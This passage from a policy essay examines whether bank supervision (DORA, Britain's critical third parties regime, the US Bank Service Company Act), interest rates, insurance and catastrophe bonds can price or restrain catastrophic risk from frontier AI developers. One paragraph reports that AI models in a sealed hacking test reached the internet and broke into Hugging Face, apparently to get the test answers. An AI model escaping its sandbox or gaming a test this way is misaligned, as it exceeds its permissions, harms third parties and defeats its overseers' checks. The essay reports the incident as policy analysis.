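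Those questions are about as close as financial supervision now comes to addressing catastrophic risk. Their effect depends on the bank's bargaining power. Suppose a bank pays a developer €20 million a year, a thousandth of the developer's €20 billion revenue. That bank alone could not make the developer delay a model. DORA helps somewhat, because it leads every bank in the EU to make similar demands, and a developer that refused them all could lose the whole sector's business.

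Even so, the bank only needs answers from the developer that satisfy the bank's own supervisor, who wants to know whether the bank could cope if the model failed. A developer could provide those answers, for example by describing its backup servers, without changing its plans for training models.

### Britain's critical third parties

In October 2025 a cloud outage hit many financial firms at once (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). A bank can check its own supplier, but it can do little about how many other banks use the same one. Some governments have therefore let financial authorities oversee critical third parties, which are outside suppliers that a large part of the financial system depends on.

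Parliament created the British regime in 2023. The Treasury designates companies by regulations under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, generally on the regulators' advice (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). The Bank of England and the PRA then oversee those companies jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets.

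A designated company must follow six broad rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* likens to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. It must also run resilience tests and assess itself regularly, as Tech Monitor reports. Regulators can gather information and can make and enforce rules specifically for these companies, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can't fine it, but they can censure it publicly or restrict its dealings with financial firms.

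The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the designated firms, which are parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, but the government expects it to stay small.

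Google is a frontier AI developer as well as a cloud company, but designation does not give financial regulators a say over how it trains models. The Treasury designated a subsidiary, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and the regulators oversee only its systemic services to British finance. The government explicitly excludes a company's wider operations from this oversight.

Banks' growing use of AI could lengthen the list of designated suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of financial firms' high-materiality systems (reported in Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). But designation depends more on how many of those systems rely on the same developer. Some of that reliance may be hard to see, because a bank can rent a model through Microsoft or Amazon without having a contract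 with the company that trained it.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities themselves decide which technology suppliers to designate as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how. Financial firms file registers of their technology contracts, which the authorities use to work out which suppliers support important functions and how easily firms could replace them. Each company selected can object before the decision is final. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them, and were still not on the list in early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

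One of the three authorities acts as "lead overseer" for each designated company. It can summon representatives to explain documents and ask for records of telephone and data traffic, under articles reproduced by the legal website Springlex (2022). Its inspectors can also enter and seal business premises under a separate article (Springlex, 2022). A company that has not complied after at least 30 days faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, under the article on the overseer's powers (Springlex, 2022). A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion averages $100 million a day, so it would owe up to $1 million a day, or about $180 million over six months.

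These penalties apply only when a company withholds information, resists an investigation or fails to report on what it has done. The overseer's recommendations on what the company should change fall under a different point of Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* and carry no penalty. A company can reject a recommendation and explain why. National authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service. The serious threat to a developer is therefore losing its financial customers in Europe.

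The overseer also has less power outside the EU. Under Springlex's *Article 36 Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), it may inspect foreign premises that a company uses to serve European financial firms, which could include a developer's offices in San Francisco, only if the company consents and the foreign authorities do not object. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* found risk managers unsure how far European regulators could control large foreign technology companies.

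Designation of an AI developer now looks likely, though nobody has set a date. *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) described it as something that could happen eventually. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist developers would probably meet the criteria in future. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Their interest makes commercial sense, because official oversight might reassure cautious banks. It also suggests that they don't expect DORA to interfere much with how they build models.

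In the meantime, the authorities can raise frontier AI with suppliers they have already designated. EIOPA (2026), the insurance and pensions authority, mentions current and planned oversight work on frontier AI. Changing the law may take longer. The European Commission must review the designation criteria and the arrangements for foreign suppliers by 17 January 2028 (EUR-Lex).

### The US Bank Service Company Act

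The American law is much older and covers suppliers of any size without requiring anyone to designate them first. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires an outside company to do certain kinds of work, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud site in Virginia.

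An American regulator could therefore probably examine some of a developer's services to banks without a new law. The only doubt comes from the services that Congress named, which are sorting cheques, posting interest, bookkeeping and similar functions. A model that processes loan applications fits fairly well, while one that helps a bank's programmers write code is harder to classify. Regulators generally keep their examination reports confidential, so the public might never hear about an examination of an AI developer. The power is also limited to work done for a bank, so it does not cover a model that is still in training and that no bank has bought.

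### What oversight of a supplier leaves out

If a developer sells its model to 200 banks and the service fails for five hours, an overseer with DORA's powers can demand to know the cause and to see the recovery plan and evidence that it works. But if the developer's staff find in tests that their next model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and no bank has lost service, the overseer would have no obvious right to the test results. It would also have no power to stop the developer from training the model further or releasing it.

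Financial supervisors have good reason to inspect the servers that banks rely on, and better security on those servers would also guard against a model being stolen or escaping. This is the best argument for supervising AI developers directly. It is weaker if a developer trains and tests its most dangerous models on separate machines.

Keeping a service running can also conflict with safety. Suppose a developer learns that a widely used model is helping attackers, and the safest response is to switch it off within the hour. Banks that rely on the model would face an outage, and the Bank of England's worst scenario includes disruption from this kind of emergency shutdown. An overseer whose job is to keep the service running might press the developer to delay. It might equally require every bank to keep a fallback, so that a shutdown would disrupt them much less. Neither European list includes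 a specialist developer, so we can only guess which would happen.

### A Canadian poll on new legislation

Canada has no such regime for technology suppliers, though some people there want one. On 29 October 2025 its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), held a workshop on AI and financial stability with the finance department, the central bank and the Global Risk Institute. *FIFAI II* reports that when OSFI asked participants which action would most strengthen resilience against risks from outside suppliers, 52 percent chose new legislation to regulate AI service providers, 44 percent chose common testing and certification, and 33 percent chose better disclosure.

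These numbers deserve little weight. Just over 50 invited experts attended, and the organisers published percentages without a count of votes. If 50 of them voted, 52 percent is 26 people, and each could pick two answers. Many worked for financial firms, which currently answer for their suppliers' failures and might want a regulator to share the burden. The participants were also voting on resilience rather than catastrophe. Only 4 percent chose mandatory incident reporting, which a government worried about dangerous models might have put near the top.

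In the discussion, participants noted that most AI suppliers operate outside financial regulation, and that banks can't easily diversify because there are so few suppliers. Some recommended the British regime as a model. If Canada copied it, its regulators would presumably face the same limits as Britain's.

### The objection that financial risk is a pretext

Even where a supervisor has the legal power to act, critics may say it is using that power for the wrong purpose. The climate debate produced two good versions of this objection.

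Cochrane's 2021 essay defined a risk as something unexpected, and a systemic financial risk as one that could bring down the whole financial system, as nearly happened in 2008. By these definitions, a climate risk to the financial system would have to be a sudden and enormous change in the weather that used up banks' capital and started a run on their short-term debt, all within the five or ten years over which a regulator can judge a bank's loans. Cochrane argued that no climate science predicts anything like this, and that hurricanes and heatwaves, though terrible, have never come close to causing a financial crisis. He concluded that the talk of risk was a pretext for industrial policy. In his view, officials wanted to steer money from fossil fuels to green energy, and were using bank regulation because voters and legislatures might refuse to do it openly.

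Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, accepted in a 2023 speech in Madrid, *Climate Change and Financial Stability*, that climate change is real but denied that it seriously threatened large banks or American financial stability. He argued that storm damage is mostly local, that property prices in exposed places tend to adjust over time, and that the shift to cleaner energy is slow enough for lenders to account for it in their contracts. He judged the risks "not sufficiently unique or material" to deserve special treatment, and worried that focusing on them would distract from other risks.

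Defenders reply to Cochrane that if a bank really could lose money on flooded houses, its supervisor should care, whatever the supervisor thinks about green energy. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in January 2023 that the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker" but did have a narrow duty to see that banks understood their climate risks. Cochrane's charge applies only when a measure goes beyond what the bank's own losses would justify.

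Replying to Waller is harder because the dispute is about facts. Carney would answer that a slow problem can produce a fast loss, for example if insurers suddenly leave a region. Others point out that banks estimate risk from past data, which reflect little of the future climate. Waller can answer that this is true of many risks, and that supervisors should therefore ask for better risk management in general. I think Waller has the better case for the largest American banks over the next few years, but his case is weaker for a regional lender or a property insurer in Florida.

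### Applying both objections to AI

Both objections are much weaker for cyberattacks than they were for climate. An attack that closes several banks and frightens their depositors is sudden and unexpected and can start a run, so it fits Cochrane's definition almost perfectly. It could also come soon. A senior executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of fears of major damage within six months. Waller might still object to a special AI programme, but supervisors have mostly avoided creating one. The ECB and the joint European statement treated AI-assisted hacking as a faster form of cyber risk and relied on existing rules.

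The answer is different in the earlier example of the bankrupt developer and the destroyed port city. Each of twenty banks lost about 0.4 percent of its capital, which a follower of Waller would reasonably call an ordinary bad loan. Justifying special treatment would require evidence that the losses would spread.

The pretext objection is strongest for a pandemic or a loss of human control. If someone wants bank supervisors to make loans to AI developers more expensive in order to prevent millions of deaths, they are using a bank rule for another purpose, and some supporters say so openly. Chatwell defended his capital scale by arguing that money is the part policymakers can act on. That may be sensible politics, but it closely resembles what Cochrane complained about.

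In the United States, a bank regulator that tried to slow down AI development through lending rules would also be an obvious target for a legal challenge. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it uses an old law to make a decision of vast economic and political significance.

Supporters can limit themselves to precautions that a bank's own losses would justify, such as security against theft, and treat the wider benefit as a bonus. Or they can openly ask a legislature for the power, which removes the pretext. But it is hard to see why a legislature willing to regulate frontier models for safety would give the job to bank examiners, who have no particular skill in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

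Cochrane accused climate regulators of helping an industrial policy that their governments favoured. But many governments now want more investment in AI, so a supervisor who made finance more expensive for AI developers would be working against official policy. When the British regulators announced their first critical third parties, they also promised to support innovation, growth and competitiveness. A supervisor in that position is perhaps more likely to do too little than too much.

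### How long the climate rules lasted

A power is only useful to the argument if supervisors keep using it, and the climate record since 2025 is mixed.

The Federal Reserve announced on 17 January 2025 that it had left the NGFS, the central banks' climate network, which it had joined in 2020. It said the network's work had grown to cover matters "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". Membership was voluntary, so the Fed needed no one's permission to leave. In October 2025 the Fed and the two other main federal bank regulators also withdrew their two-year-old climate risk principles for large banks. They argued, much as Waller had in Madrid, that general standards already required banks to manage all their important risks.

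The SEC's rule was halted even sooner. The commission adopted it in March 2024, requiring listed companies to disclose climate risks and, in some cases, emissions. Opponents sued, and a month later the SEC suspended the rule while the courts considered it. After the change of government, the commissioners voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule, though it remained on the books. In September 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. By then, no company had been required to disclose anything under it.

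The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a group of banks, not a regulator. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support and promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025 under pressure from Republican politicians, some of whom alleged that the alliance broke competition law. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer of 2025. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to end it as a membership organisation but keep its guidance available.

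The EU kept its reporting law but cut it heavily. The original plan would have covered about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed removing about 80 percent of them, and in December negotiators agreed to keep only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The Council gave final approval in February 2026. The law retains double materiality, so the companies it covers must still report the harm they do to others. But the new threshold would exclude a frontier developer with fewer than 1,000 employees, even though such a company could easily have a huge effect on the world.

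In Britain, by contrast, the PRA replaced its 2019 climate expectations with a longer and more detailed statement, SS5/25, on 3 December 2025, and gave banks and insurers six months to review where they fell short. The new expectations still allow each firm to respond in proportion to its risks and still apply only to banks and insurers.

The outcome of climate-related financial regulation depended more on the country than on the regulatory tool. American regulators dropped both disclosure rules and guidance for banks, while British and European supervisors kept pressing banks even as the EU cut its demands on other companies. This is a problem for using the same approach with AI, because most leading frontier developers are American. A British or European supervisor can protect local banks without American regulators, but it can't do much about AI training in California.

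Legal form also mattered. The Fed could leave a voluntary climate network with one announcement, as it did in January 2025, whereas DORA is a binding law that only the EU's legislators can repeal. Britain's regime is also statutory, although the Treasury can remove a company from the list. Supervisors who have given up on climate are still working on cyber risk. The Fed, for example, was questioning banks about autonomous AI in October 2026.

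## Whether markets can price a catastrophe

The argument's third premise is that someone can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe and put a price on it. Lenders, shareholders and insurers are the obvious candidates because pricing risk is part of their work, but they price only the money they themselves could lose. In a catastrophe, that would be a small part of the damage.

### What owners and lenders could lose

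Shareholders aren't personally liable for their company's debts. If a court orders the company to pay more than it has, the shareholders lose their shares, and the victims never receive the rest. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it could owe. The damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it.

Let *p* be the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe in a given year, *L* the harm in dollars, and *E* the value of the owners' shares. The owners' expected loss each year is at most

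*p* × min(*L*, *E*)

where min(*L*, *E*) means the smaller of the two. As long as the harm is smaller than the value of the shares, the owners could bear all of it. Any harm beyond that costs them nothing.

Suppose a developer has shares worth $1.5 trillion, owes lenders $6.2 billion, and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The probability and the damage are assumptions, because nobody knows the true figures, but $10 trillion is not absurdly high. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

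The expected harm is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. The owners bear at most 1 percent of $1.5 trillion, which is $15 billion, and the lenders at most 1 percent of $6.2 billion, which is $62 million. The other $85 billion or so falls on people who never invested in the company.

Now suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn the developer an extra $20 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe that year. The owners' expected losses would rise by $15 billion, leaving them $5 billion ahead, so a rational board that served only its shareholders would release the model early. But when everyone's losses are counted, the early release costs $80 billion more than it earns.

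Lenders would need about one extra percentage point of interest, or $62 million a year, to make up for a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If the chance doubled, they would need $124 million. But if the harm rose from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, they would still need only $62 million, because they can't lose more than they lent. The price of debt can reflect how likely a disaster is, but not how large it is once the harm is enough to make the company insolvent. A developer that cut the potential damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would not get a lower interest rate from its lenders.

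The victims might also collect much less than the owners lose. A developer's share price depends mostly on expected future profits, which a court can't give to victims once the customers have gone. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that much of a young AI company's value lies in its ideas and its staff, who can leave.

Trout nevertheless doubts that this is the industry's main problem. He thinks commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pay a liability of that size, though a smaller start-up might go bankrupt. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence do more damage. He may be right about a $20 billion accident,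 but even the largest developers are judgment-proof against a $10 trillion one. The race makes this worse, since the winner keeps the profits while its possible losses stay capped.

### Why extinction leaves no trace in relative prices

An ordinary disaster hurts some investments more than others, so the difference between their prices shows how worried investors are. Extinction hurts every investment equally, so worry about it would not show up as a difference in prices.

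A careless AI developer and a chain of bakeries might each issue a bond that promises $100 next year. Ignoring interest, the bonds are worth $95 and $100 if the developer has a 5 percent chance of going bust for ordinary reasons and the bakeries have none. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the developer's model kills everyone before the bonds pay, the developer's bond falls to $85.50 and the bakeries' bond to $90. Both lose 10 percent of their value, so the developer's bond is still worth 95 percent of the bakeries' bond, even though only the developer creates the danger.

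In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) derive the same result in a general model. In their model, an asset's price is an average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how useful an extra dollar would be to investors at the time of each payoff. The weight is zero for every asset after extinction, so the ratio of a risky asset's price to a safe asset's price depends only on the futures in which people survive.

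The strategist Peter Berezin once based investment advice on this. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10 percent and told clients to "stay bullish on stocks". He reasoned that such a war would make shares worthless, but also everything else, so investors might as well own what would do well if the war never came. *Pricing existential risk*, a commentary on his advice in the Oman Observer that Daily Maverick also carried, discusses whether investors can therefore ignore existential risk altogether.

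The third premise holds only if the market charges a dangerous developer more than a safe one, and market participants have no reason to charge more for the risk of extinction.

### What interest rates might reveal

The prospect of extinction does not change relative prices, but it could change the general level of interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. If they save less, borrowers must offer more to attract their money, and the real interest rate (after inflation) rises. People who expect AI to make them very rich would also save less, because an extra dollar will mean little to them later.

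A standard formula makes the argument precise:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and γ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 3 percent. Adding either a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction or an extra percentage point of growth raises it to 4 percent.

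In an earlier online version of the work, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly wrong. Their evidence that growth and interest rates move together comes from inflation-linked government bonds in four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts in 89 countries. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a signal because good AI outcomes might raise share prices while bad ones might lower them.

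Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which leading companies released new AI models. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. In their simplest economic model, this means that a typical release led investors to expect slower growth, or to cut their estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points. By bliss they mean growth so fast that nobody lacks anything. Doom and bliss have the same effect on bond yields in the model because money stops mattering in both. Slower expected growth seems the more likely explanation, if AI moved the yields at all, because it would be surprising if each new AI model had made investors less afraid of extinction. The paper finds a statistically significant result for longer-dated bonds, but this depends on treating the release dates as random.

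Economic models differ even on whether the prospect of transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model with each result. In the first (Maresca, 2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push interest rates up well in advance. In the later model, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. If the later model is right, low bond yields are weak evidence that investors expect little from AI.

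Even if Chow and colleagues are right, their work could be of little help to a regulator who wants to discipline AI developers. A higher real interest rate would apply to every borrower, and a developer could not lower its own rate by being more careful. The rate might show that markets expect a large change in the whole economy, but it would not distinguish expected catastrophe from expected prosperity.

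A trader who bets on extinction cannot collect any winnings if it happens. The trader can profit only if other investors become frightened first, while there is still time to spend the money, so professional investors have a weak reason to study the question.

### The dispute over the carbon premium

Climate risk is easier for markets to price than catastrophic AI risk. Climate damage builds up gradually, thousands of listed companies contribute to it in very different amounts, and researchers can measure each company's emissions in tonnes. If investors think polluters are riskier, they should pay less for polluters' shares and so earn a higher return on them. Researchers call this extra return the carbon premium, and it raises the polluter's cost of capital.

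Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found such a premium in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (2021). Among American companies between 2005 and 2017, those with higher total emissions had higher share returns, even after adjusting for size and other characteristics that predict returns. So did companies whose emissions were growing faster. But Bolton and Kacperczyk found no premium for emissions intensity, which is emissions per dollar of sales.

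That exception left room for doubt, because total emissions partly measure how much business a company does. If two steelmakers use the same furnaces and one sells twice as much steel, it emits about twice as much carbon. Bolton and Kacperczyk defend the measure by arguing that a government aiming for net zero has to cut total emissions, regardless of how much companies sell.

Jitendra Aswani, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal challenged the result in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2024). Many companies don't publish their emissions, so data sellers estimate them, largely from the company's industry and size. The researchers found that returns were linked to these estimates but not to the emissions companies disclosed. Investors may have been responding to the ordinary business facts used in the estimates rather than to carbon emissions.

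In *Carbon Returns across the Globe* (2025), Shaojun Zhang objects to comparing a company's returns with its emissions in the same year, because investors don't learn the emissions figure until many months later. A company that sells unusually well in 2019 also emits more that year, and its share price rises on the good sales, so the comparison will find that high emissions go with high returns. When Zhang counted emissions only from the time investors could have known them, carbon-heavy companies in the United States had lower returns than cleaner ones, and the worldwide difference was no longer significant.

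Defenders of the premium have a reasonable answer to part of this. If investors became more worried about carbon during the years studied, they would have sold polluters' shares. The falling prices would have caused poor returns in those years, even as investors began to demand higher returns for the future. Poor past returns therefore don't prove that polluters can raise money cheaply.

So it is still uncertain whether a carbon premium exists, even with years of data. A similar study of AI developers would have perhaps half a dozen large companies to compare, and no measure of their danger comparable to tonnes of carbon. If investors do charge the more dangerous developers more for capital, that would be very hard to show.

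### Insurers have been withdrawing

Insurance is the usual remedy for a judgment-proof company. The law makes the company buy cover for damage it couldn't pay for itself, and the insurer charges a premium that rises with the risk. The company then pays for a possible disaster gradually, through its premiums, and can lower them by taking care. Trout explains that the law has to require this insurance because a company has no reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay.

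Requiring companies to carry insurance has worked in at least one dangerous industry. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied an insurance requirement that made it harder for Texas oil and gas companies to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small companies cut production and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

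Insurers have mostly avoided covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how more than 60 American insurers asked for permission to exclude AI from their business policies. By April 2026, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests. One insurer excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because an opposing lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

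Most of these exclusions apply to companies that use AI, and insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may choose not to. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. But AI developers are also short of cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic has warned investors about insurers' limited capacity. Specialist AI policies, which are mostly for companies that use AI, have limits of $25 million to $50 million.

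Insurers have two good reasons to be nervous about AI. First, losses could arrive together. A fire insurer with 10,000 customers in different towns expects only a few fires a year, but if 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, one fault could produce 10,000 claims in a week. Second, insurers can't see what they are covering. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, the broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Gallagher Re thus comes close to denying the third premise, even though it would profit if the premise were true.

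An incident in July 2026 showed how poorly existing contracts fit this kind of risk. OpenAI was testing some models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its account.

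The withdrawal may be temporary. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American insurance scholars, argue that fears about uninsurable AI will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and a separate market might grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS wants to speed up that growth with a shared database of AI incidents and licensed bodies that verify AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of these bodies, sponsored the research. More data would help insurers price the risk of chatbots giving bad advice, but it would help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened.

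### Compulsory insurance with a state backstop

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If thousands of businesses had to buy $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would exclude the worst disasters and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, known as captives, and no outsider would inspect them.

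He would instead require a few frontier developers to each buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and he would ban captives. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and to threaten developers with a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers if they don't form one.

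At 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer that halved its risk might save $60 million to $100 million a year in premiums if the insurer noticed. In the example above, halving the risk would already save the owners $7.5 billion a year in expected losses. The premium therefore adds very little to the incentive for a developer worth $1.5 trillion to reduce its risk, although it could give a start-up worth $1 billion a strong one.

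The better reason for Trout's plan is that the insurer would inspect developers. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, visits power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. An AI insurer with $2 billion at stake could refuse to cover a developer until it improved its security. This would be useful even if the insurer badly mispriced the cover.

The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security, and arguably helped finance criminals by paying ransoms. Trout replies that insurers who can't judge a company's precautions can still charge by its size and type of business, which discourages it from growing too fast. Such pricing may slow a dangerous industry, but it doesn't reward careful developers over careless ones. Trout's own survey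 of past disasters also found that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about but struggle to measure, and badly with those they never considered. Few had considered terrorism on the scale of the September 2001 attacks before they happened.

The loss could also be too large for insurers to cover. Trout puts the total spare capital of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for fires, cars and hurricanes. He accepts that no commercial insurer could cover extinction, and hopes that precautions against smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely.

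Several proposals would have the state help cover losses too large for insurers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones. CSIS prefers a structure like the one for American nuclear power, where each operator buys private cover, all the operators contribute to a second layer after an accident, and the government backs both. A report by insurers and AI researchers puts the private layer at about $500 million and the industry's layer in the low tens of billions.

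A nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred known reactors, so officials can easily tell when the nuclear scheme applies. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in many countries, and lawyers could argue for years about whether these were one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack counted as an act of war, with roughly $1.4 billion at stake, and settled in January 2024.

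If the state covers the top layer for free, victims are more likely to be compensated, which is good in itself. But the developer still pays nothing for harm above the industry's layer, so the original problem remains. Trout suggests the government could charge for this cover. Under the earlier assumptions, a fair yearly premium for everything above $20 billion would be 1 percent of $9.98 trillion, or $99.8 billion. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.1 percent, the premium would be about $10 billion. Officials would have to choose between these figures without a market to guide them. The premium would in effect be a tax on frontier AI, and a legislature would have to defend it as a tax, though it might be a good one.

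### Catastrophe bonds and the problem of the trigger

A catastrophe bond lets investors take the place of an insurer. They put money into a special company that holds it in safe assets, and the business seeking protection pays them a high yearly return. If a disaster defined in the contract happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damage. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, they get their money back. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

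AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier developers. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to its score in an independent index of safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, as the third premise requires, and investors could compare one developer's bond with another's. The index does not exist yet, though several organisations that test models could contribute to it.

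The proposal's estimate is that investors would demand a return of 10 to 14 percent a year. This is based on an average annual loss of 2 percent of their money, plus four to six times that loss as compensation for accepting an unfamiliar risk. With a multiple of five, the return is 2 + 5 × 2, or 12 percent. But an average loss of 4 percent and a multiple of two also gives 12 percent, so someone who saw only the price couldn't tell whether investors thought the danger was 2 percent or 4. Investors also can't lose more than they put in, so the price wouldn't reflect the size of any disaster that caused losses beyond that amount.

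The contract also has to define a catastrophe, and AI Frontiers considers three ways of doing so:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate, but victims and investors might wait many years for a verdict.
- Something measurable happens, such as a model taking control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. This is quick, but a harmless event might qualify while a terrible one doesn't.
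- AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible, but a careful developer's investors could lose money because of a careless rival.

It suggests combining the first two. A measurable event would freeze the money, and a court would later decide whether to release it.

Pandemic bonds show how badly a measurable trigger can fail. The World Bank sold some in 2017 that would pay out only after a certain number of deaths in more than one country. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because nearly all the deaths were in that one country. A trigger for AI would be even harder to define, because much of the evidence would be in the developer's own computer logs.

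Supporters of a variant called AI risk bonds, which covers the failures of today's systems and leaves extinction aside, would let each developer write its own definition. They argue that no regulator can list every way an AI system might misbehave, and that investors would demand a higher return for poor definitions. Investors would dislike a vague definition, since they couldn't tell when they might lose their money, but they should welcome a very narrow one. If a bond paid victims only when a model caused a blackout on a Sunday in February, its buyers would almost never lose anything and would accept a low return. Somebody who represents the victims would therefore have to approve the wording.

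Most early AI catastrophe bonds would also be small. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which five developers each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, perhaps growing to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. A disaster big enough to trigger the bonds would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors who held both would lose on both at once. Some investors, though, might use the bonds as part of a bet against technology companies.

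| Source of money | Most it might pay | Share of $10 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy (CSIS) | $50 million | 0.0005% |
| OpenAI's reported cover (CSIS) | $300 million | 0.003% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | $500 million | 0.005% |
| Largest commercial cover for one company (Trout) | $20 billion | 0.2% |
| All spare capital of US property and casualty insurers (Trout) | $1.1 trillion | 11% |

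### Making developers liable for one another

Because insurers have so little money compared with the possible harm, Friedman would require other AI developers to contribute. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, its rivals would have to cover the rest. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, by making other insurers contribute to its customers' claims.

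Suppose that the developer worth $1.5 trillion has four rivals with a combined value of $3 trillion. The five companies could together lose up to $4.5 trillion, so the industry's expected loss rises from $15 billion to $45 billion a year, out of $100 billion of expected harm. This is a far larger change than any insurance policy could make. But the $4.5 trillion figure is optimistic, because investors would probably sell every AI company's shares after such a disaster, and the rivals might be worth much less by the time a court ordered them to pay.

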